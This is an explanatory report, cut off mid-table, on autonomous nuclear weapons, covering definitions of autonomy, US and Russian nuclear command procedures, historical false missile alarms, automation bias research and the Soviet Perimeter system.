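# Autonomous nuclear weapons: collateral damage, reliability and human control

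## What counts as an autonomous nuclear weapon

An autonomous nuclear weapon is a nuclear weapon system in which software makes at least one of the choices to launch, to select a target or to detonate, with no further human decision. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and machines already do much of the work around them. Satellites detect missile launches, computers calculate where a missile will land, and missiles steer themselves after launch. Letting software make one of the three choices would go beyond these tasks and is far more disputed.

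Most public argument about autonomy in weapons concerns conventional arms. Governments conduct it largely under a UN convention on conventional weapons, which excludes nuclear weapons, as Boulanin (2019) points out in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. The vocabulary for autonomous nuclear weapons still comes from that debate. States have not agreed on a common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says that people also routinely confuse the narrower labels.

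### Automatic, automated, autonomous

An automatic device gives one fixed response to one trigger, like a landmine that explodes when something presses on it. An automated system follows a longer set of prewritten rules. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, holds height and heading and corrects for wind. An autonomous system starts from a goal and works out how to reach it. A drone would be autonomous if it planned its own route without satellite navigation, found a target and chose how to strike it. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, nobody has yet fielded a drone that does all of this, though Russia has come closest.

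These are differences of degree, and they can mislead when applied to nuclear weapons, because a crude trigger takes a decision away from people just as completely as a neural network does. If a state wired its missiles to a single radiation sensor, an engineer would call the arrangement automatic, but it would count as an autonomous nuclear weapon here because no person would decide on the launch. Autonomous nuclear weapons may be more likely to use simple machinery than complex software. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cite other analysts who expect nuclear systems to run on hand-written "if-then" rules rather than machine learning, because the consequences of failure would be so severe.

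### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes what the person does. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. For example, a pilot chooses a tank and fires a missile that guides itself to that tank. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships have guns that can fire on incoming missiles unaided, because no sailor could aim fast enough, but an officer can switch them off. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the individual attack. A drone, for instance, circles over an area and dives on the first enemy radar that starts transmitting.

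The US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes systems with a human on the loop, which the directive classes as supervised. By the same logic, a nuclear system that fires unless someone objects counts as autonomous, because a person who could have stopped a launch has not decided to make it.

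The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can mean judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon rather than manual control of each shot. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

"Human in the loop" also means little unless one specifies which act the human is in the loop for. Hruby and Miller report that in 2020 the head of US Northern Command told Congress he wanted people on the loop rather than in it for detecting nuclear missiles, because machines are faster. He did not propose changing how the decision to fire is made, so a state could follow his advice and still correctly claim that a human remains in the loop for launch.

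### From warning to detonation

Nuclear employment is the military term for the use of nuclear weapons, including the choice of targets, weapons and timing. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of sensors, people, links and procedures through which a state decides on and orders that use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions that US doctrine assigns to nuclear command and control. Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of the forces. Planning produces and revises the plans for using them. Situation monitoring gathers and assesses information on forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making includes review and consultation about use, and force direction carries out the decision, including any order to stop. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant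 general, stresses that the famous moment of decision comes at the end of a long process. The steps below follow the American system, about which the most is public, in a case that begins with a warning of attack.

Machines do almost all of the detection. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and large ground radars then track the missile and check the satellite data against the missile's flight path. Software in the radars sorts objects by type and calculates launch and impact points. Trained crews maintain the radars, set their priorities and do a final check that the data are valid.

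People first play a substantial role at the assessment stage. A satellite detection sets off an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, where analysts check whether the detection is real, look for radar confirmation and review the calculated path and likely target. If they believe the threat is real, they immediately inform military and political leaders; if they judge it an error, they don't pass it on. In Russia, Hruby and Miller write, the system automatically sends its warning to the leadership, while a duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning should go no further. The American analysts are in the loop for the warning because they decide whether to pass it on, while the Russian officer, who can only argue against it, is closer to being on the loop.

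In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and may consult advisers but needs nobody's consent. Machines supply the maps, the tracks and the estimated time left. If the president means to fire before the incoming warheads land, there may be only minutes to decide. In other crises, Shanahan notes, leaders could have days or weeks.

Planners largely choose targets and weapons long before any crisis. They use software to help match weapons to targets, then assemble the results into a set of options from which the president picks. People make these choices, but many of them do so years in advance, without knowing the circumstances in which a president would use their plan.

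To transmit the order, officers in a command centre turn the decision into a short coded message and send it over several networks at once. Machines handle the encryption and much of the routing. According to Hruby and Miller, the American system has more than 200 separate parts and is more than 30 years old. They think artificial intelligence could help by continually finding the best surviving path for a message, which would not delegate any decision about using the weapon.

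Launch is the last step at which a person can refuse. Crews in underground control centres or aboard submarines compare the launch message with codes they hold, and at least two officers must act together to fire, after which the sequence is automated.

A computer aboard a ballistic missile steers it for the few minutes that its engines burn, using instruments that measure the missile's motion. The warheads then separate and coast towards their targets. Nobody can call an intercontinental missile back or destroy it from the ground. A bomber crew, however, can turn back at any point before releasing its weapons.

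The warhead also detonates without human action. Devices inside it confirm that it has experienced the forces of a real flight, and a fuze sets it off at the height planners selected.

A ballistic missile does everything by itself after launch, but hardly anyone calls it an autonomous weapon, because people have already chosen its target and launch time. The Department of Defense draws the line in the same place for conventional arms, and classifies a munition that homes in on a target a person selected as semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on which choices people have delegated to machines, not on whether machines take part.

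The American test fits nuclear weapons imperfectly. It depends on who selects the target, and it lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon control the "timing of when to fire" as long as an operator chooses the targets. Read literally, it might class a system as semi-autonomous even if the system launched by itself, on signs of an attack, at cities and bases that officers had listed years before. When to fire a conventional missile during a battle is often a technical detail, but launching a nuclear missile is a decision to start or join a nuclear war, so the definition used here treats launch as a separate choice.

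### Advising, launching, carrying

A state could delegate nuclear choices to software in three rather different ways.

Advisory software might merge sensor data, estimate what an enemy is doing or rank a president's options, but a person would still decide. By the definition above, this is not an autonomous nuclear weapon. Hruby and Miller regard decision support as fairly low-risk and probably stabilising, though they say it needs more research. Shanahan is more worried. He grants that handing over launch authority is the gravest danger, but he thinks states can recognise and forbid it fairly easily. Advice is harder to restrict, because a program in an ordinary intelligence system, far from the nuclear forces, can shape what a leader believes without the leader knowing that a program was involved. The two views are compatible, since Hruby and Miller are discussing tools that a state adopts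 deliberately, while Shanahan is concerned with influence that nobody planned.

Automated retaliation is a system that launches nuclear weapons, or releases authority to launch them, when preset signs of a nuclear attack appear. The usual example is Russia's Perimeter, which dates from Soviet times, although most analysts believe it still needs a person's authorisation. The missiles can be ordinary because all the autonomy is in the command system, so someone who inspected only the missiles would miss it. *Defining Autonomy* advises the Pentagon to count software that selects targets and directs weapons in conventional war as a weapon system itself. The same argument applies to nuclear launch software, perhaps even more clearly. Hruby and Miller advise states against automated retaliation altogether.

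The remaining form is an uncrewed carrier, such as a drone aircraft or underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, that chooses its own route or target. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is the example people usually cite. A vehicle that only steers around obstacles on its way to a harbour an officer named resembles a cruise missile with better navigation, but one that can pick a different harbour, or decide for itself whether and when to detonate, counts as an autonomous nuclear weapon. Hruby and Miller favour a ban on fully autonomous carriers until the technology is better understood and proven, because the software of 2021 could not reliably identify objects, navigate without satellites or resist cyberattack.

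It is hard for outsiders to establish how much of this exists. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state meant to put artificial intelligence directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures, but he thought it almost certain that AI would enter the neighbouring conventional systems. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

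### Collateral damage and unintended engagement

Collateral damage is death, injury or destruction suffered by civilians and civilian objects that were not the target. The law of war allows some collateral damage but limits it with two rules. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

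Two further definitions in the Pentagon's directive link such harm to how machines behave. They date from 2023 and may be out of date, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to issue an update.

The Department of Defense defines "failure" as any real or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. Besides broken parts, the possible causes include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding mistakes, cyberattack, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. The department defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is sensible for an air-defence gun, but it fits nuclear weapons awkwardly because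 they spend almost their entire lives not attacking, as their owners intend.

An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage, meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon can therefore hit its intended target and still produce an unintended engagement if it kills too many people nearby. This matters for nuclear weapons because their effects reach far beyond the point of aim.

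Read literally, the definition would still not count a strike ordered because of a false alarm as unintended, provided the warheads went where the leader meant them to go and civilian harm stayed within the permitted limits. Yet this is the accident that people most fear from these systems, so a study of autonomous nuclear weapons has to cover wars started by mistake as well as warheads that go astray.

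Any state that considers delegating one of these choices faces two questions. Can anyone predict the harm to civilians well enough to judge whether it would be excessive? And can the system work as intended in conditions that no one has ever been able to rehearse?

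## False warnings of attack and the human check on them

Missile-warning systems have produced false alarms since the first American missile-warning radar entered service in 1960. People have recognized every known false alarm before a leader ordered a launch. Anyone who wants software to act on a warning needs to know how people recognized these errors and whether a program could do the same.

### How a signal becomes a warning

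When a warning satellite detects heat, software compares the pattern with those of earlier rocket launches. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the US Senate's armed services committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that this comparison can go wrong because other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A system set to ignore weak signals may miss a missile, but one that reports everything gives its operators more irrelevant detections than they can handle.

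American command posts assess the detections through three levels of conference call. Duty officers hold the first, a missile display conference, whenever the data need explaining. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones, plus 78 about detections of possible threats to North America. The second, a threat assessment conference, brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these in 1979 and 1980. The third, a missile attack conference, includes the president, and nobody had called one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported.

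Radar provides a check on heat sensors because it sends out radio waves and measures their echo from solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket flame in heat readings, but radar will detect no missile in flight. Heat sensors can likewise help expose a false radar warning caused by an echo from the moon, since they will detect no flash at a launch site. A source of error in one kind of sensor therefore usually doesn't affect the other. Engineers call the use of both kinds dual phenomenology, because it relies on two physical phenomena.

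Waiting for the second sensor takes time, because a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, an official history, write that satellites gave perhaps 27 minutes' warning of missiles flying over the North Pole and the northern radars gave 15. Waiting for the radar would use up about 12 of the 27 minutes. Missiles from submarines near the coast leave far less time, and the coastal radars of the period gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

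Two kinds of sensor also stop being independent once their data pass through the same computer. In 1980 the satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main American command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). NORAD also sent the other three its own processed version. The remaining radars sent data only to NORAD. A fault in NORAD's computers could therefore put a false attack on the other three posts' screens even when every sensor was working correctly.

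### Moonrise, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and set off NORAD's highest alarm level. The radar had been in service for five days. It swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and its computer worked out an object's path from where it crossed them. The moon crossed the lower beam, but the computer predicted no point of impact. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, NORAD's staff therefore treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues add that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, did the same.

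Neither history records how long this judgment took. The moon reached the upper beam 20 minutes after it reached the lower one. The radar gave only about 15 minutes' warning, so a real missile would probably have landed by then.

Popular versions are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the radar reported a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* (Today I Found Out) puts the number of missiles at nearly 1,000. In another familiar story, an officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, learned that he was in New York, and concluded that Moscow was unlikely to attack. The official accounts of the incident contain none of these details. A television re-creation that Time's *Television* described did include the missing impact points, along with officers who considered advising Washington to retaliate.

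Engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed, and engineers found each cause only after it had raised an alarm. Test equipment caused some, and vehicles near the radar reflectors caused others. Satellites and their fragments caused more until engineers made another modification in July 1961.

### Test data on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, part of a computer test, appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. The false data also reached the Pentagon and other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

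In a memo to President Carter, collected in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, reported that NORAD's operators couldn't tell immediately that the warning was false. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could also see data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds they noticed things that would not have happened in a real attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches to match the display. The radars were working too, and they detected no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. The officers ruled the warning false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

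Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the displays showed the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack, while Brown stressed the "many quickly identifiable anomalies". Both can be right, because the simulation was realistic but the sensors showed no attack.

Accounts also differ on how far the armed forces reacted. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had received orders to raise their alert. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president aboard.

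The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false warning to software that was running in a test and somehow transferred to the live display. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, which the paper calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

The best-known story about the November alarm may actually describe a later one. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. But the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, when a false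 alarm did begin in the middle of the night.

Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without advance warning had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data again went out as real, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). This time staff recognised the problem immediately and no forces reacted.

### A faulty circuit, 1980

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, despite the doubtful data, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes. After twelve,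 the Pentagon's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards it indicated that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. The threat assessment conference still did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, and by then an airborne command post in the Pacific had taken off.

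A faulty circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages caused the false warning. To test the lines, NORAD constantly transmitted messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack. The same equipment had caused a six-second false display on 28 May, and the fault returned on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

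Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive. Brown had already written that the June failures further weakened his confidence in the computers. He was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real alarm.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at each step. They were less sure that crews searching for the source of false data would recognise a real attack that came straight afterwards. The National Security Archive also cites Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, who argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

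Alert measures can alarm the other side too. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983, and a research rocket, 1995

The record is thinner for the two best-known Russian cases. Most of what people know about the first comes from later interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. He told the journalist David Hoffman that after about five minutes he decided to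 report a false alarm, though he was still unsure. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov's job was to pass warnings to his superiors, and he had no authority to launch nuclear weapons, though popular accounts credit him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither Russia nor the United States would decide to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system. That is a government's assurance about its own procedures, and nobody can know how Soviet leaders would have reacted if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

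On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off northern Norway on a path like that of an American submarine missile. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, officers tracking the rocket worked out that it was not heading for Russia.

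Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Many writers consider this the closest a false alarm has come to causing a launch, while others suspect he was exaggerating to look strong during an unpopular war in Chechnya. The crew knew no more about the rocket's purpose than a computer would have, because the only useful information was in a letter they had not seen.

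### Why most warnings are false

The officers who doubted their screens were also right about the probabilities. The base rate of nuclear attack, meaning how often one actually happens, is extremely low, so most alarms from even a very accurate system will be false.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a warning is real:

P(attack | warning) = P(attack) × P(warning | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(warning | attack) + P(no attack) × P(warning | no attack)]

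Nobody knows the true numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days there would be, on average, one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. About 1 per cent of warnings would therefore be real.

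If there are 100 false alarms for each real attack, a check that passes every real attack but only 1 false alarm in 100 leaves about one false alarm for each real attack, provided its errors are independent of the warning system's. A warning that passes this check is real about half the time. A check that relies on the same data as the system will tend to repeat its mistakes. If it passes half of the false alarms, 50 remain for each real attack, and the chance that a warning is real rises only from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

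| Check on the warning | Chance it is real if the daily risk of attack is 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance it is real if the daily risk is 1 in 10,000 | Average time between false alarms that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 50% | 27 years |
| Independent check that passes 1 false alarm in 100 | 50% | 99% | 2,700 years |
| Check that repeats mistakes and passes half of false alarms | 2% | 66% | 55 years |

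The third column could describe a severe crisis. The sensors are no better than before, but a warning is far more likely to be real because an attack has become more likely. A false alarm is therefore especially dangerous in a crisis, because officers would have good reason to take it seriously. The table also assumes that false alarms stay equally common, although both sides might be moving forces and testing missiles.

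The actual false-alarm rate has at times been much higher than 1 day in 10,000. Three of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted followed false indications, or about one false alarm every seven months. If the daily risk of attack is again 1 in a million, about 1 in 5,000 warnings serious enough to prompt such a conference would have been real.

One of the three happened on 3 October 1979, when a radar registered a falling piece of an old rocket as a missile launch off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got a call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

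### What machine learning changes

Machine-learning software, which finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, could help sort real warnings of attack from false ones. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The program is meant to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect readings that suggest a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data.

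Better filtering would reduce false alarms, which would be valuable, as the arithmetic above shows, but some of the gains don't need machine learning. After June 1980, NORAD added ordinary programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data that went into it.

A machine-learning program would have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to learn from, because no such attack has ever happened. Engineers do have plenty of data on single test launches. Wainstein and colleagues report that an American radio system detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches of intercontinental missiles, or 94 per cent, in 1966 and 1967. But a test launch is a poor guide to hundreds of missiles flying at once, perhaps after an attack on the sensors themselves, so engineers would have to train the program on simulations of that.

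The 1979 false alarm illustrates the trouble with simulations, because it was one itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have judged the attack real, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would show. This claim is too strong if the AI could read each sensor directly. Brown's report shows that the satellites and radars detected nothing, so an AI that compared their data with the display could have found the mismatch, as the officers did. An AI that received only NORAD's processed data could not have made that comparison.

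Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. Learning systems can also fail on inputs unlike their training examples, sometimes while reporting high confidence. Moonrise over Greenland and sunlight on clouds were both new to the systems that misread them. They were new to people too, but people could ask whether an attack made sense. Agahi doubts that software would have the political and military context to judge this.

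An enemy might also try to deceive the software. Horowitz and colleagues describe attacks in which false data cause a neural network to misidentify something with high confidence, and others that corrupt the data it learns from. When they wrote, nobody knew of a complete defence against the first kind. Older equipment could also be deceived, but officers could treat radar jamming itself as a possible sign of attack.

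Machine learning may make the human check harder. In June 1980 officers could see that the numbers on their screens made no sense. If a program had given them only a conclusion and a confidence score, they would have had much less to question. The 2025 essay notes that people generally can't trace how an advanced learning system reached its answer.

### How well people check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer who simply agrees with the computer because of this bias adds almost nothing to the warning, like the check in the last row of the table.

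*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured this effect in students doing a simulated flying task. The instruments were always correct, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. If officers passed false alarms at that rate, only about 1.5 per cent of confirmed warnings in the illustration above would be real. Warning crews, however, have far more training than students and far more at stake.

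Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment using a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The experiment also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

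In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected people's trust. A short course on AI might therefore increase an officer's trust in it without improving the officer's judgement, but the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not test training.

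A small medical trial from 2025 suggests that training people to use AI does not fully protect them from its errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI six written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, against about 85 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors. Diagnosis is very different from missile warning, but the doctors were professionals working in their own field.

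None of these experiments reproduces a nuclear alert. The officers of 1979 and 1980 rejected what their computers showed, so people do not always defer to machines. But those officers had separate sensor data and reasons to distrust the equipment. Both could disappear if software merged all the data into one assessment and was nearly always right in routine use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes the extreme case, in which automated systems handle everything from the sensor data to a confident recommendation. A human is still formally in the loop, but the leader has no other information.

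### People also make mistakes

Defenders of automation can reply that people caused some of these alarms and handled others badly. Staff connected a test computer to the live system in 1979, and Russian officials failed to pass on Norway's notice in 1995. In 2007 the US Air Force accidentally moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another, and no warning computer was involved. It would be unfair to compare software with a perfectly alert and informed officer.

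Horowitz and colleagues are more positive, arguing that automation has made airliners and nuclear power stations safer and could do the same for parts of nuclear operations. Faster processing could give leaders more time to think, and better communications could carry their decisions more reliably. But airliners are a favourable comparison because they fly millions of times under fairly predictable conditions, and engineers can learn from each failure. There is no similar experience of detecting real nuclear attacks, and even proving that a warning system has a low error rate would take a very large number of tests.

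The strongest argument for automating the assessment of warnings is that it could save time. Gates wrote that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, while the formal assessment in 1979 took six to eight. If software could gather the evidence in seconds, officers could spend the remaining minutes questioning it. But a government could also use the time saved to launch sooner. Horowitz and colleagues expect that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation.

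After June 1980 the American military improved both the machines and the human check. NORAD installed an alarm that would sound whenever its equipment sent a message reporting a missile attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff placed restrictions on moving forces in response to computer-generated warnings, according to a document from the National Security Archive. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data from the sensors.

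## Letting software decide whether to strike

An officer who doubts a warning can telephone another command post, or ask why an enemy would attack with only five missiles. If software makes the decision, its designers must decide in advance how it will distinguish a real attack from everything else. They could write a rule, a list of conditions that together trigger a launch. Or they could use machine learning to train a model, in which case nobody writes down what it should do in each situation. During the Cold War, Soviet engineers designed a rule for nuclear launch. As far as outsiders know, no state has let a trained model decide whether to launch, but researchers have had such models play fictional nuclear powers in simulated crises.

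### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is a Soviet, and now Russian, system for sending a launch order to missiles after an attack has destroyed the leadership. Its best-documented part is a group of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight they broadcast the order directly to the missile silos, so it doesn't have to pass through headquarters that may no longer exist. The "partially automatic" system began combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped perfect it.

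*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the clearest account of how Perimeter fits into Soviet procedure. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command, which opened the channels for the order. Sending it probably required a conference call between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the armed forces' top headquarters). They could send the preliminary command on a warning alone, because it did not launch any missiles. Before ordering retaliation, they would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm the attack.

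The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch by itself. The post first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a more detailed account of these checks from a Wired article based on an interview with Yarynich. A senior official would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors for ground tremors, radiation and air pressure would then look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they found any, the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to order retaliation. If the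 links had failed, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a junior officer just out of the academy.

Accounts of the last step conflict, even among people who worked on Soviet missile forces. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), an interview-based study for the Pentagon, includes a December 1992 account from General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces. He described a fully automatic system that would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders were dead. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and a pressure wave would trigger it, without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off by accident, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

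Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, contradicted Korobushin's claim that the system existed. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The institute's director and a senior Communist Party official approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it, apparently while he was chief of the General Staff, and the engineers never built it. According to Surikov, Akhromeev was following Korobushin's advice.

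A 1985 text by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the party's military-industry department, supports Surikov. In the text, published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006), Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He is unlikely to have written this if the armed forces already had such a system. He also wanted to tell the adversary about the proposed system, since a secret one could not deter anyone.

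Podvig concludes that the Soviet system never operated automatically, and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to judge the situation. He adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the crew of the reserve command post had. Korobushin may have confused the transmitter rockets, which existed, with the automatic trigger, which apparently did not. The record of his interview is a summary written from notes, so the error could also have come from the note-taking.

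Even the size of the crew is uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the Wired article, describes a single man with a launch button, while the journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in an underground bunker.

If a crew takes the last step, Perimeter is not an autonomous nuclear weapon by the definition used here. Software might still determine when the power to order a nuclear strike passed from a national leader to a duty officer. Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that this officer would have hardly any information beyond the system's own reports of an explosion and a broken link.

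Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter still exists but have not explained how it works. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that it was operational. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had ordered two submarines to move. Podvig thinks Russia's basic command procedures have probably stayed the same since Soviet times, but he infers this from the country's unchanged strategic position, and today's procedures may differ in some respects.

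### One rule, three cases

A simplified example with no human crew makes the weakness of this approach easier to see. Suppose a state programs a computer to launch missiles at its main rival if sensors detect a nuclear explosion on home territory and the leadership does not answer. According to the sources, Perimeter had more safeguards than this.

| What has happened | Explosion detected? | Leadership silent? | Rule's output | Who gets hit |
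|---|---|---|---|---|
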